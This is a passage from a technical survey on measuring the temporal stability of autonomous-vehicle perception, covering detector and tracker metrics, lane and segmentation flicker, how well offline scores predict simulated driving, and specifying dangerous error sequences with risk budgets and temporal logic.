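More accurate detectors are not always more stable. TransFusion is the most accurate of the 11 detectors but ranks seventh in stability. Wang and colleagues suggest that the camera images it uses help it find objects but give only indirect information about their distance. CenterPoint is the least stable, though three others are less accurate.

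However, the general conclusion is wrong for these 11 detectors. The correlation between accuracy and stability scores is 0.83 across all of them and 0.96 across the ten that use only lidar. Part of this correlation probably comes from how the stability index is calculated, since a detector that finds more objects gets fewer zeros. Accuracy therefore gives a fairly good first estimate of a lidar-only detector's stability, but a poor one for other types of detector.

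Stability falls with an object's distance and rises with the number of lidar points on it, up to about 125 points. Detections of pedestrians and cyclists are much less stable than those of vehicles. CenterPoint, for example, scores 68.40 for both pedestrians and cyclists.

### Training a detector to be stable

Ordinary training compares each output with the label for its own frame, so it does not penalise errors that differ between successive frames. Wang and colleagues added a second penalty to do this. During training, the detector processes two nearby frames, each randomly flipped, rotated and scaled. The software undoes these changes, measures the errors for each object in both frames, and penalises the difference. The method adds no computation when the detector runs in the car.

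The next table shows the effect on CenterPoint after a short period of extra training.

| Extra training | Vehicle accuracy | Vehicle stability | Pedestrian accuracy | Pedestrian stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.73 | 80.52 | 69.50 | 68.40 |
| Without the new penalty | 73.70 | 80.93 | 69.55 | 68.35 |
| With two altered copies of one frame | 75.57 | 85.42 | 70.18 | 71.87 |
| With frames up to 16 apart | 74.54 | 86.00 | 67.82 | 73.14 |

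The vehicle index rose from 80.52 to 86.00. Most of the gain came from comparing two altered copies of the same frame, which alone raised the index to 85.42. Comparing frames from different times added another 0.6 points for vehicles and 1.3 for pedestrians, but lowered accuracy by 1.0 and 2.4 points respectively. The most stable version was less accurate on pedestrians than the original detector, so a team that chose it for its stability would miss more people or locate them less accurately.

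The gain also depends on the detector. The same method raised the stability score of DSVT, which was already more stable, only from 84.90 to 85.81. Giving a detector several lidar frames at once can also improve stability. With four frames instead of one, a version of PV R-CNN improved from 85.17 to 87.50. Its accuracy rose too, but it needed more computation.

### What tracking metrics add

Detection metrics leave out the tracker. Tracking metrics count two kinds of interruption. An *identity switch* occurs when an object's track gets a new identity, and a *fragmentation* when a track stops and later resumes. MOTA, the score from the earlier tracking experiments, combines identity switches with ordinary detection errors:

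$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{misses} + \text{false detections} + \text{identity switches}}{\text{labelled objects in all frames}}.$$

A newer score, HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy), gives detection and identity equal weight. At a given overlap threshold,

$$\text{HOTA} = \sqrt{\text{DetA} \times \text{AssA}}.$$

DetA is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, misses and false detections. AssA is the average, over all correct detections, of how well each detection's whole track matches the real object's whole path. The final score is the average over many overlap thresholds.

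The two scores can differ greatly. Suppose a pedestrian is visible for 90 frames and the detector finds her exactly in every one.

| What the tracker does | Identity switches | MOTA | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one identity | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Changes identity once, halfway | 1 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Alternates between two identities in every frame | 89 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Starts a new identity after every third frame | 29 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

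The last row is the case from the tracking example in which the estimated walking speed never rose above 0.93 metres a second. HOTA is the better warning in this case. But it has the same value for one switch as for 89, because it depends on how many frames each identity covers and not on the order of those frames. An evaluator who wants to find flickering identities still has to count the switches.

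Two other measures are more relevant to braking. The *time to first track* runs from when an object becomes visible to when the tracker first reports it, and the *longest gap* is the longest period without a report after that. Both are in seconds, so an engineer can multiply them by the car's speed to estimate how far it travels in that time. If the tracker never reports an object, the evaluator should count the whole time it was visible, since leaving the object out would exclude the worst failures from the average.

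### Why a good tracker hides an unstable detector

A tracker is supposed to compensate for detection errors. Once a track has started, a tracker that can coast for half a second without a detection can follow a pedestrian continuously even if the detector finds her in only every third frame. Her identity stays the same, so metrics that count identity switches and gaps show no error. However, the estimate of her speed is less certain, and the tracker will take longer to detect that she has stopped or turned.

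Wang and colleagues give this as a reason to measure the detector separately, but their own results show less hiding than the argument suggests. They ran the same tracker on ten detectors, and the correlation between the Stability Index and MOTA was 0.95. Both scores fall when the detector misses objects, which may explain much of the correlation. Still, two detectors can rank in opposite order on the two scores. SECOND's Stability Index is 0.85 points higher than CenterPoint's, but its MOTA is 1.03 points lower.

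Tracking scores can also miss errors that arise after the tracking stage. In Tempe, Uber's software tracked Herzberg until the crash, so a tracking score that ignored labels could have been excellent. A simple addition would be to count how often each track's label changes, just as the fragment error counts appearances and disappearances.

### Measuring without labels

All the metrics so far need people to label every object in every frame and keep its identity consistent across frames. Chen and colleagues assumed that real objects move smoothly and last more than a few frames, and designed measures that a robot could compute from its own output. An evaluator links the detections into tracks and measures how much of the output belongs to tracks shorter than three or ten frames, how many frames are missing inside tracks, and how many tracks have a gap. To measure jitter, the evaluator uses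 a Fourier transform to split each box's movement into slow and fast components, and counts the fast ones as errors.

On a set of labelled videos, the detector RetinaNet was more accurate than the older SSD, with an average precision of 65.6% against 63.0%, but its continuity error was higher, at 0.943 against 0.862. Chen and colleagues explain that RetinaNet detects more of the difficult objects, but only some of the time. SSD misses these objects completely, so they have no tracks in which gaps could raise its continuity error.

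Their method for stabilising the output shows how easily such a score can improve. It suppresses short tracks and fills gaps by extrapolating each object's movement. This reduced SSD's continuity error from 0.862 to 0.029, and the measures for gaps fell to zero because the software had filled every gap. The score does not measure the delay in reporting real objects.

### Measuring detection delay

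Delay needs a separate measure, the simplest being the time from the first frame in which an object is visible to the first frame in which the detector reports it correctly. Lowering the confidence threshold shortens this delay but produces more false detections, so evaluators should compare detectors at the same false-detection rate. This measure excludes computing time, which streaming evaluation covers.

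The measured detection delay depends on when timing starts. A person 50 centimetres wide who walks out from behind a van at 1.4 metres a second takes nearly 0.4 seconds to come fully into view. Timing from the first visible pixel rather than from full visibility therefore adds up to 0.4 seconds to the same detector's measured delay.

The average delay can also be misleading. The table again compares independent and persistent misses, with a 5% miss rate and ten frames per second in both cases.

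| Measure | Independent misses | Persistent misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment error | 0.095 | 0.010 |
| Frame pairs that score zero on the Stability Index | 9.8% | 7.0% |
| Average detection delay | 0.005 s | 0.05 s |
| Share of pedestrians first detected at least 1 s late | About 10⁻¹³ | 1.9% |
| Longest gap in a minute, on average | 0.2 s | 1.6 s |

The detector with persistent misses is almost ten times more stable by the fragment error and slightly more stable by the Stability Index. Its average delay is just 0.05 seconds. Only the last two rows show that about one pedestrian in 50 stays undetected for a second or more, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in one second. For safety, the worst few percent of delays and gaps matter more than the average.

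### Comparing segmented images

A segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as road, tree or building. An evaluator can measure flicker as the share of pixels whose label changes from one frame to the next, but a moving camera changes what each pixel shows. Suppose a post stands 10 metres ahead of a car and 2 metres to the side, and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The post appears 200 pixels from the centre of the image. After the car moves forward 1.4 metres, the post appears 233 pixels from the centre, so the labels at both positions change even if the network labels every pixel correctly.

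The remedy is to warp one frame onto the next before comparing them. For each pixel, the evaluator uses the measured distance to work out which point in the world it shows, then uses the camera's new position to find that point in the next image. If $w(p)$ is the new location of pixel $p$ and $S_t$ the label map for frame $t$, the flicker is

$$\text{share of pixels } p \text{ with } S_{t+1}(w(p)) \neq S_t(p).$$

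This works for stationary surfaces. For moving objects, the evaluator also has to estimate how each object has moved, often from the apparent motion of its pixels.

*Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (Jamwal, 2026) tested how much of the flicker in drone footage comes from the camera's movement. In 20 frames from each of five scenes, 30.25% of pixels changed label. After warping to correct for camera movement, 26.24% still changed, so camera movement explained only about an eighth of the measured flicker. Some of the rest may come from moving objects or from errors in the distances used for warping. The frames were also sampled sparsely from each flight, so the view could change more between them than between successive video frames.

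Jamwal then divided the world into cubes 20 centimetres wide and recorded every label each cube received. The stability of a cube is the share of its labels that belong to its most common class. The average over the scenes was 0.957, but cubes seen only once raise the average because they always score 1. In a version of the test with three classes, 58% of the cubes had been seen only once. Cubes with at least two observations averaged about 0.87.

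This flaw can reverse the meaning of a result. When Jamwal added an error of 0.3% to the distances, the stability score rose from 0.957 to 0.978, even though the labels had not improved. The errors scattered observations of the same surface into different cubes, so fewer cubes had a second label that could disagree with the first. Reports of a map's stability score therefore need to include how often the system saw each place.

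### Flickering and missing lanes

For lane markings, *Recursive Video Lane Detection* (Jin, Kim and Kim, 2023) classifies each lane in every pair of successive frames as stable if the detector finds it in both frames, flickering if in only one, and missing if in neither. The flickering rate and the missing rate are the shares of the last two cases.

The researchers first had to repair the labels in an existing dataset. Annotators had marked only the visible parts of each lane, so the labels themselves broke up and vanished from frame to frame. The researchers filled in the hidden parts and left out videos in which too much was hidden. The repaired dataset is better for measuring flicker, but it lacks some of the hardest scenes.

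On this dataset, a detector that processed each frame alone had a flickering rate of 5.3% and a missing rate of 19.7%. When it could also use its output from the previous frame, the flickering rate fell to 1.4% and the missing rate to 16.7%.

These two rates also show how persistent the misses are. If lanes vanish about as often as they reappear, each detector's overall miss rate is the missing rate plus half the flickering rate. For the single-frame detector, that is 22.4%, and a missed lane has an 88% chance of being missed again in the next frame. For the detector with memory, the figures are 17.4% and 96%. The average gap grows from about 8 frames to about 25, partly because some lanes were never found. This is more direct evidence of long runs of real misses than the tracking studies offer. It also suggests that memory mostly removes short gaps and leaves the long ones.

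A low flickering rate means little without the missing rate, because a lane missed in both frames can't flicker. In a stricter test on another dataset, a detector called MMA-Net had the lowest flickering rate, 20.0%, compared with 20.3% for the researchers' own design. But MMA-Net missed 42.8% of lanes in both frames, while the researchers' design missed 30.6%. Among the pairs of frames in which the detector found the lane at least once, MMA-Net flickered in 35% and the researchers' design in 29%.

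Jin and Kim (2024) argue in *OMR* that reducing missing lanes is more important than reducing flicker. On the repaired dataset, their newer detector, which also estimates where vehicles hide the markings, has a slightly higher flicker rate (1.6%) and a slightly lower missing rate (16.2%). Their priority is reasonable for a car that must know where its lane is, but a lane that keeps appearing and disappearing could be the greater problem for a planner that can follow a map when no lane is visible.

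### The main trap: stable but wrong

An output that never changes is stable, even if it is always wrong. A detector that never reports a pedestrian has no fragment error, and a box that is always two metres too far away doesn't shake. Zhang and Wang deliberately left constant errors out of their metric because accuracy scores already cover them, but this works only if people read both scores together.

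The clearest demonstration comes from the occupancy networks that Yu and colleagues studied, which label small cubes of space around the car. The consistency score is 100 minus the percentage of cubes that change their label between successive frames, with separate scores for moving and stationary objects. To test the score, the researchers smoothed a network's output over time with a simple filter:

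$$\text{new output} = \alpha \times \text{current frame} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{previous output}.$$

The accuracy in the next table is the IoU averaged over all classes of object.

| Output | Consistency for moving objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 58.1 | 20.3 |
| Moderate smoothing ($\alpha = 0.45$) | 67.2 | 17.7 |
| Heavy smoothing ($\alpha = 0.15$) | 89.2 | 11.8 |
| Smoothing corrected for the car's movement ($\alpha = 0.35$) | 61.7 | 20.1 |
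| The researchers' add-on | 60.6 | 20.7 |

Heavy smoothing raised consistency by more than half but cut accuracy by over 40%. With $\alpha = 0.15$, a new object takes five frames to outweigh the empty space stored in the filter, and an object that has left persists for as long. The corrected filter was slightly more consistent than the add-on and almost as accurate as the original network, and it needed no training.

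The problem arises partly because this score treats every change as an error. A car driving past leaves some cubes and enters others, so a correct output has to change. Evaluators could reduce the problem by computing the same score for the labels and treating an output as suspect if it changes much more or much less than the labels do.

Even that comparison would miss an output that changes at the right rate but has the wrong class throughout. In Tempe, the system labelled Herzberg a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and for most of that time it predicted a path in the next lane. This was the steadiest period in the last four seconds, and it included the last chance to stop. Jamwal could not test for such errors in the drone footage because each sequence had only one frame with suitable labels.

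### Choosing a metric

| Metric | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | Labelled frames | Misses, false detections, badly placed boxes | Order of errors |
| Fragment error | Labels with identities | Frequent appearing and disappearing | Length of gaps; objects never found |
| Centre, scale and ratio errors | Labels with identities | Shaking boxes | Constant errors |
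| Stability Index | 3D labels with identities | Changes in confidence, position, size and heading; misses | False detections; persistence of misses |
| MOTA | Labels with identities, a tracker | Detection errors and identity switches | Few but serious switches |
| HOTA | Labels with identities, a tracker | Tracks that cover only part of an object's path | Order of identity changes |
| Detection delay, time to first track, longest gap | Labels with identities and times | Late reports and long gaps | Shaking boxes; false detections |
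| Chen and colleagues' measures | A tracker, no labels | Short tracks, gaps, jitter | Objects never found; delay |
| Flicker after warping | Distances and camera positions | Changing labels on fixed surfaces | Labels that are always wrong |
| Flickering and missing rates | Lane labels in successive frames | Unstable and absent lanes | Length of gaps |
| Grid consistency | Successive grids | Cubes that change their label | Delay from smoothing; constant errors |

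For a pedestrian detector, a reasonable minimum would be to report average precision, the longest gaps and the longest detection delays, plus a jitter measure if the tracker depends on steady boxes. All of these metrics can miss rare failures when the dataset is small. The validation set in the Waymo test has about 40,000 frames, a little over an hour of driving at ten frames a second. A dangerous gap that occurs once in a hundred hours would most likely not appear in it, and the detector would then score the same on every metric in the table as one without that fault.

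## Do better perception scores predict safer driving?

A team that chooses a detector for its high average precision or its short gaps expects the car to have fewer collisions. The team can check this only by having the car drive, at least in simulation. Detection scores have predicted collisions fairly well when researchers compared whole detectors, but they are a much poorer guide to single decisions, because a better detection often makes the car's next action worse.

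### Three ways to test

An open-loop evaluation plays back the same frames whatever the software decides, so the effects of its errors never build up.

Some benchmarks add a little feedback to recordings. *NAVSIM* (2024) lets a planner choose one path and moves a simulated car along it for a few seconds. The planner gets no new images and the other road users repeat their recorded movements, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classifies NAVSIM as open-loop. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduces the benchmark's second version, which adds a stage with synthetic images that depend on where the first path led.

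Engineers can also replay perception errors. They run the detector on a recorded drive, note which objects it missed, misplaced or falsely detected, and feed the same errors to the planner while a simulated car moves freely. This leaves out the effect of the car's movement on perception. If the simulated car brakes and stays 30 metres from a pedestrian, the planner may still receive the errors the detector made at 15 metres in the recording.

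Full sensor simulation generates a new image or lidar scan for each position of the car, so stopping early changes the detector's next input. Bench2Drive does this with a game engine, and a newer simulator, AlpaSim, uses neural rendering to make the images look more realistic. Simulated images still differ from real ones, the simulations don't reproduce the full variety of human reactions, and many simulators don't model latency.

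### Correlations with simulated driving

Several studies have compared scores on recordings with the results of simulated drives. Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks that turn camera images into steering commands (*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, 2018). Schreier, Renz and colleagues paired each of 16 lidar detectors with the same tracker and planner and drove each combination on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator (*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, 2023). Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar drove 82 variants of a driving network on the same routes (*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, 2025). Wang, Jiang and colleagues collected published results for planners with scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive (*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, 2026).

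The table gives the correlations without their signs. A value of 1 is a perfect relation and 0 is none.

| Study | Score on recordings | Result of driving | Systems | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared steering error, front camera | Completed trips | 45 | 0.39 |
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared steering error, three cameras | Completed trips | 45 | 0.77 |
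| Schreier and colleagues | Average precision | Driving score | 16 | 0.81 |
| Schreier and colleagues | Average precision | Collisions | 16 | 0.90 |
| Schreier and colleagues | nuScenes Detection Score | Driving score | 16 | 0.85 |
| Schreier and colleagues | nuScenes Detection Score | Collisions | 16 | 0.91 |
| Aich and colleagues | Error weighted by uncertainty | Driving score | 82 | 0.69 |
| Wang and colleagues | NAVSIM score | Driving score | 8 | 0.90 |

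Among detector scores, the nuScenes Detection Score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and velocity, predicted collisions well. A version of average precision that gives nearby objects more weight predicted them even better, with a correlation of 0.955. Scoring a detector on recorded data took about four minutes, while driving with it took three days, so a reliable score would save a lot of time.

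With only 16 detectors, however, the 95% interval around 0.85 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95, so it is unclear which score is best. Eight of the 16 were versions of the other eight stopped halfway through training, which widens the range of quality and makes a high correlation easier to get. Schreier and colleagues also computed the scores from logs of the simulated drives themselves. A fixed recording contains no situations that the detector's own errors caused, so scores computed from one might predict driving less well.

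Their car calculated each object's speed from its last two positions and ignored objects tracked for fewer than four frames in a row, so jitter and flicker could both affect the car's driving. But the researchers didn't test a stability metric. The closest they came was velocity error, one of the quality measures in the nuScenes score. Removing all of those measures lowered the nuScenes score's correlation with the driving score only from 0.85 to 0.82.

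Scores for whole driving networks have a more mixed record. Two of the networks that Codevilla and colleagues trained had similar steering errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed made a large error in a turn, which barely affects an average over a long recording. The correlation between scores and driving performance rose from 0.39 to 0.77 when the researchers added images from cameras that faced left and right. These images resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course, which is rare in recordings of good driving.

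The same study tested a score that added up steering errors over successive frames, because a steady bias eventually causes a crash while random errors mostly cancel out. Surprisingly, this did not improve the correlation.

The best scores from 2018 also did worse in a harder test. Two scores that ignore small steering errors had correlations of 0.65 and 0.64 with completed trips. Aich and colleagues found that the same two had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score on longer routes with dense traffic. Their own score gives more weight to errors where the network is uncertain. They measure this uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off.

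The correlation of 0.90 for the NAVSIM score comes from just eight planners. An older measure, the distance between the planned and recorded paths, had no clear relation to how well the planners drove. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 for seven planners, though the values in their table give −0.14.

A high driving score also isn't the same as safety, because it rewards progress as well as avoiding collisions. Of the eight planners, SafeDrive had the best collision score on recordings but ranked fifth in simulated driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this ranking to penalties for slow driving, but they also say that the scoring rules for these eight results exclude slow driving from the driving score, so the cause is unclear.

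Some of the gap between scores on recordings and scores in driving comes from how long the car drives. In tests of *NAVSIM*, shortening the closed-loop drives from 15 to 4 seconds raised the correlation between the two. Letting the other vehicles react made little difference. In those scenes, the accumulated effect of the car's own actions probably mattered more than whether other vehicles reacted to it.

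### When a better detection makes the decision worse

Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, measured the effect of better perception one frame at a time. They ran the same detector on small images, 320 pixels wide, and on larger ones of 640 pixels, which take longer to process. A simple controller then chose to keep speed, slow down or brake hard. If $L$ is a penalty for braking too little or too much, the value of the larger image is

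$$V = L(\text{decision from small image}) - L(\text{decision from large image}),$$

so a negative value means that the better image led to a worse decision.

Across all 850 labelled nuScenes recordings, using the larger image changed the penalty in 2,893 of 34,149 frames. It made the decision worse in 46.9% of those frames. Across all the datasets, controllers and planners in the main results, that share ranged from 34% to 62%. Using the larger image in every frame lowered the total penalty by 1.1%, but the interval ran from an 18.3% increase to a 17.4% reduction.

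With larger images, the software detected more real objects but also made more false detections. On a subset of 85 recordings, the controller reacted to a new false detection in 76% of the frames where the decision got worse. Correct detections could also do harm. In one frame, the software detected a bus beside the car's path only in the larger image, but wrongly located it in the path, and the car braked hard.

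In a control experiment on flicker using another dataset, KITTI, Cong and Luong kept a detection only if it had appeared in three successive frames. This removed 26–32% of detections and added 0.2 seconds of delay, but the share of worse decisions changed by at most 6.8 percentage points. So brief false detections were probably not the main reason better images led to worse decisions.

They then tested whether these single decisions affected what happened later. The test used 60 scenarios from nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded drives, and a published planner called PDM-Closed:

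1. They ran the detector on the recorded images at both sizes and noted its errors at each moment.
2. From a state where the image size affected the safety of the planned path, they started two simulated drives.
3. One drive used the errors from the small images throughout. The other used those from the large image for the first step and then switched to the small ones.
4. They added up the penalties for collisions and for passing too close over the next eight seconds.

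Of 193 pairs of drives with a full eight seconds, 63.7% had the same total penalty. In the other 70 pairs, the better first decision led to the better outcome 57.1% of the time. The interval runs from 40.5% to 73.2%, so the result is consistent with either chance or useful prediction. The interval is wide partly because the 193 pairs come from only ten recordings. At the same rate of agreement, ruling out chance would take five to six times as many pairs with different penalties.

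The large share of unchanged outcomes is unsurprising, because the planner can correct its path at the next step. Several bad frames in a row would leave it fewer chances to do so, but this test changed only one frame at a time.

Cong and Luong also ran full sensor simulations in CARLA. On 219 Bench2Drive routes, a car that used the small images scored 4.2 points lower than one with perfect information about its surroundings. Using the larger images recovered 0.9 of those points, with an interval from −0.6 to 2.5. In another test, they changed the image size for a single frame at each of 172 moments. Only six of the resulting changes in outcome were larger than 95% of the differences between repeated runs of the same software. Chance alone would produce about nine, so any effect of a single frame was too small to distinguish from the simulator's variation between runs.

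### Simulating realistic errors

A perception error model generates new errors instead of replaying recorded ones. Engineers compare a detector's output with labelled recordings and estimate how often it misses objects, how long the misses last and how far its positions are off, perhaps separately for each distance and type of object. In simulation, the model adds errors to the true list of objects and passes the result to the tracker and planner. The error rates can depend on the simulated distance, so braking can change later errors, which it cannot do in replay. The model does not account for causes of error that its designers left out, such as an unusual coat.

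Piazzoni and colleagues' 2020 paper on modelling perception errors, with its two-state chain for persistent misses, takes this approach. Position errors can persist in a similar way:

$$e_t = \rho\,e_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\sigma\,w_t,$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the error, $\rho$ its correlation from one frame to the next, and $w_t$ fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Changing $\rho$ changes how long errors last but not how large they are.

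In a worked example, a car travelling at 50 km/h first has a clear view of a pedestrian when she is 40 metres ahead. To stop in time, it must start braking within two seconds, or 20 frames. It brakes once the detector has found her in three frames in a row. The detector misses her in 5% of frames, and its position errors have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. In the persistent case, a miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, and $\rho$ is 0.9.

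| Result | Independent errors | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Car starts braking too late | 1 in 10 million encounters | 1 in 95 encounters |
| Detection appears or disappears | 0.95 times a second | 0.10 times a second |
| Typical speed error, from two successive positions | 1.4 m/s | 0.45 m/s |

Independent noise hides the long gaps and makes flicker and jitter look worse than they are. An engineer who tuned a tracker with this noise might smooth its output heavily, which adds delay, and never see the gaps that cause most of the late braking.

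### From a confusion matrix to a probability of stopping

A team can sometimes calculate the effect of wrong labels without running a simulation. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) starts from a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each label for each type of object. In one of the paper's matrices, the detector labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as another object with probability 2/15 and as nothing with probability 3/15.

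They combine the matrix with the car's control rules to make a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A state here consists of the car's position and speed. For each state, the algorithm goes through the possible labels, looks up the state to which each label would take the car, and adds up the probabilities:

$$P(s \to s') = \sum_{y\,:\,K(s,y)=s'} C(y,x).$$

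Here $x$ is the true object, $C(y,x)$ is the probability that the detector labels it $y$, and $K(s,y)$ is the state the controller chooses. A program called a model checker then calculates how likely the car is to meet a requirement about the whole drive, such as "if there is a pedestrian, stop in cell 56".

In their example, the road is a row of cells, and the car moves forward by as many cells as its speed. Its speed can change by at most one per step. If it starts in cell 1 at speed 10, it covers $10 + 9 + \dots + 1 = 55$ cells while slowing down and stops exactly in cell 56, so it must slow down at every step. On the first nine steps, the labels "pedestrian" and "other object" both make it slow down, with a combined probability of 12/15. On the last step only "pedestrian" makes it stop, because the car passes other objects at speed 1. The probability of stopping in the right place is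 therefore

$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9 \times \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.089.$$

Badithela and colleagues print the result as 0.895, ten times too high.

The calculation multiplies the probabilities because it assumes that errors at different steps are independent. A confusion matrix does not show whether they are. If the detector instead keeps its previous label with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise draws a new one from the matrix, the confusion matrix stays the same, but the probability of stopping rises to 56%. If the label never changes during the approach, the probability is 67%.

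Persistence helps this car because it needs ten suitable labels in a row. The same persistence would harm a car that needed to recognise the pedestrian only once in ten steps.

| Requirement | Independent labels | Label kept with probability 0.9 | Label never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable label at all ten steps | 8.9% | 56% | 67% |
| "Pedestrian" at least once in ten steps | 99.998% | 82% | 67% |

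The independence assumption can therefore make a system look much safer or much more dangerous than it is. Engineers could remove this assumption by adding the previous label to each state of the Markov chain. They would then need to count how often one label follows another, which requires recordings in their original order. The published method also assumes that the object stays still and that the error rates are the same at every distance.

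Even within these limits, the method shows that a detector that finds more pedestrians but raises more false alarms makes the car more likely to stop both for real pedestrians and when there are none. Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising either precision or recall cannot satisfy all the requirements.

### Does a steadier detector crash less often?

None of these studies changed only a detector's stability and then counted collisions. The Stability Index study measured detection and tracking but not driving. MomAD, the planner that reuses its previous plan, produced steadier plans and completed slightly more drives successfully, but its design changed in several ways at once.

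A higher stability score might even accompany more collisions. The detector with persistent misses has a much better fragment error than the other detector, but in the braking example it makes the car brake too late about 100,000 times as often.

An error model would let researchers test directly whether the duration of perception errors affects the collision rate. They could keep the miss rate and the size of position errors fixed, vary only how long the errors last, and drive the same routes with each version. They would need many runs, because collisions are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the collision rate from 5% to 4% of independent runs, they would need about 6,700 runs of each version, or 30 times the number of routes in Bench2Drive.

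## How can a dangerous sequence of errors be specified and bounded?

To limit the error sequences that cause crashes, engineers first have to define them. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines a hazardous misperception pattern as a driving situation paired with the sequences of perception errors that lead to a crash in it.

One example is a car waiting to turn left at a junction. The hazard is that it starts to turn when an oncoming car is too close to stop. This could happen if the software misses the oncoming car, or misjudges its position or speed, for several frames. The same errors would do no harm if the waiting car were parked.

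If $S$ is the situation and $M$ the pattern of errors, the probability of a crash of this kind is

$$P(\text{crash}) = P(S) \times P(M \mid S) \times P(\text{crash} \mid S, M).$$

Engineers can estimate the three factors separately. The first depends on the roads and traffic, and the second depends on the detector. Engineers can estimate the third by injecting the errors into simulated drives. They can then add up the results for all the situations, include an allowance for situations nobody has thought of, and treat the total as a risk budget.

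### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues work through one situation, a car approaching a stationary car. They use PointPillars, a lidar detector, with test data from KITTI, a set of drives recorded in a German city. The detector runs ten times a second, and the tracker drops an object after nine misses in a row, as in Salvi and colleagues' stopped-car scenario.

The car is travelling at 40 km/h and starts to brake gently 34.7 metres from a stationary car. If the tracker loses the stationary car, the software may stop braking and speed up. In the worst case, this happens 19.65 metres away, when the moving car has slowed to 7.9 metres a second. After accelerating for 0.48 seconds, it needs 15.4 metres to stop under maximum braking and has 15.5 metres left. The tracker can bridge nine missed frames, and 0.48 seconds is about five more, so a crash takes at least 14 misses.

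The approach lasts at most 55 frames. Salay and colleagues therefore define the pattern as at least 14 misses in 55 frames, in any order. This is cautious, because two separate runs of seven misses would count although the tracker would bridge both. They also assume that every occurrence of the pattern ends in a crash. If each frame has a miss probability $p$ and the misses are independent, the probability of the pattern is

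$$\sum_{k=14}^{55} \binom{55}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{55-k}.$$

They measured $p$ separately for crowded scenes, those with more than ten objects within 40 metres, and added a margin for sampling error.

| Scenes | Test frames | Cars missed | Miss rate with margin | Probability of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1 in 87,000 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 1 in 485 |

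Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total, so the combined probability is at most 1 in 10,000 per approach. With one approach every 500 metres, that is at most one crash every 5,000 kilometres. No company could accept that rate, but the actual rate could be far lower.

### How reliable is the limit?

Crowded scenes account for 89% of the calculated risk because so few were sampled, even though the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them than in other scenes. The 4.5% miss rate in crowded scenes comes from three misses in 67 frames, so the true rate is very uncertain. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same miss rate, the combined limit would be about nine times lower.

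The margin for crowded scenes is also too small. Salay and colleagues calculated it with a normal approximation, which is unreliable with only three misses. The upper end of an exact 99% interval is about 15%, not 11%. That raises the combined limit about sixteenfold, to one crash in 640 approaches.

The independence assumption is a more serious problem. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. Suppose the detector never recognises one in every 1,000 stationary cars. This adds 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate, well within the margin for ordinary scenes. But the pattern then occurs in at least one approach in 1,000, ten times the published limit. The tracking example's figure of 1.3% for 14 persistent misses in a row is more than a hundred times the limit.

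The method allows a different formula for each condition. Errors caused by rain might be independent from frame to frame, while errors caused by a car's reflective paint would last throughout the approach. Engineers would then need to know how often each condition occurs and how long its errors last, which they can't learn from separate frames.

Salay and colleagues could avoid the independence assumption by counting how often the pattern occurs in complete approaches. To show with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 approaches, they would need about 30,000 approaches without a single occurrence. At one approach every 500 metres, that is 15,000 kilometres of driving. By assuming independence, they reached their bound with 1,546 frames.

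### Writing the requirement as a formula

Engineers can also write a requirement that rules out dangerous sequences and let a program check it. Temporal logic, a notation for such requirements, adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "if". The symbol $\Box$ means "in every frame from now on" and $\Diamond$ means "in at least one frame from now on". A subscript such as $[0,3]$ restricts either operator to the current frame and the next three.

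Older temporal logics describe a fixed set of signals, such as speed and steering angle, but the number of objects in a camera image keeps changing. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) therefore adds "for every object" ($\forall$) and "for some object" ($\exists$), and can store the frame in which it selected an object. Arizona State University's patent *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles* describes TQTL in detail. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) introduces Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which adds areas and overlaps. An engineer can use STPL to require that an object's box overlap its box in the previous frame.

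Suppose the detector must never miss a pedestrian within 20 metres for more than three frames in a row. In slightly simplified notation,

$$\Box\,\forall g\,\big(\Box_{[0,3]}\,\text{near}(g) \Rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,3]}\,\text{found}(g)\big).$$

In words, whenever a pedestrian $g$ is within 20 metres for four frames in a row, the detector finds $g$ in at least one of them.

A second requirement is that an object's label does not change unless the object does:

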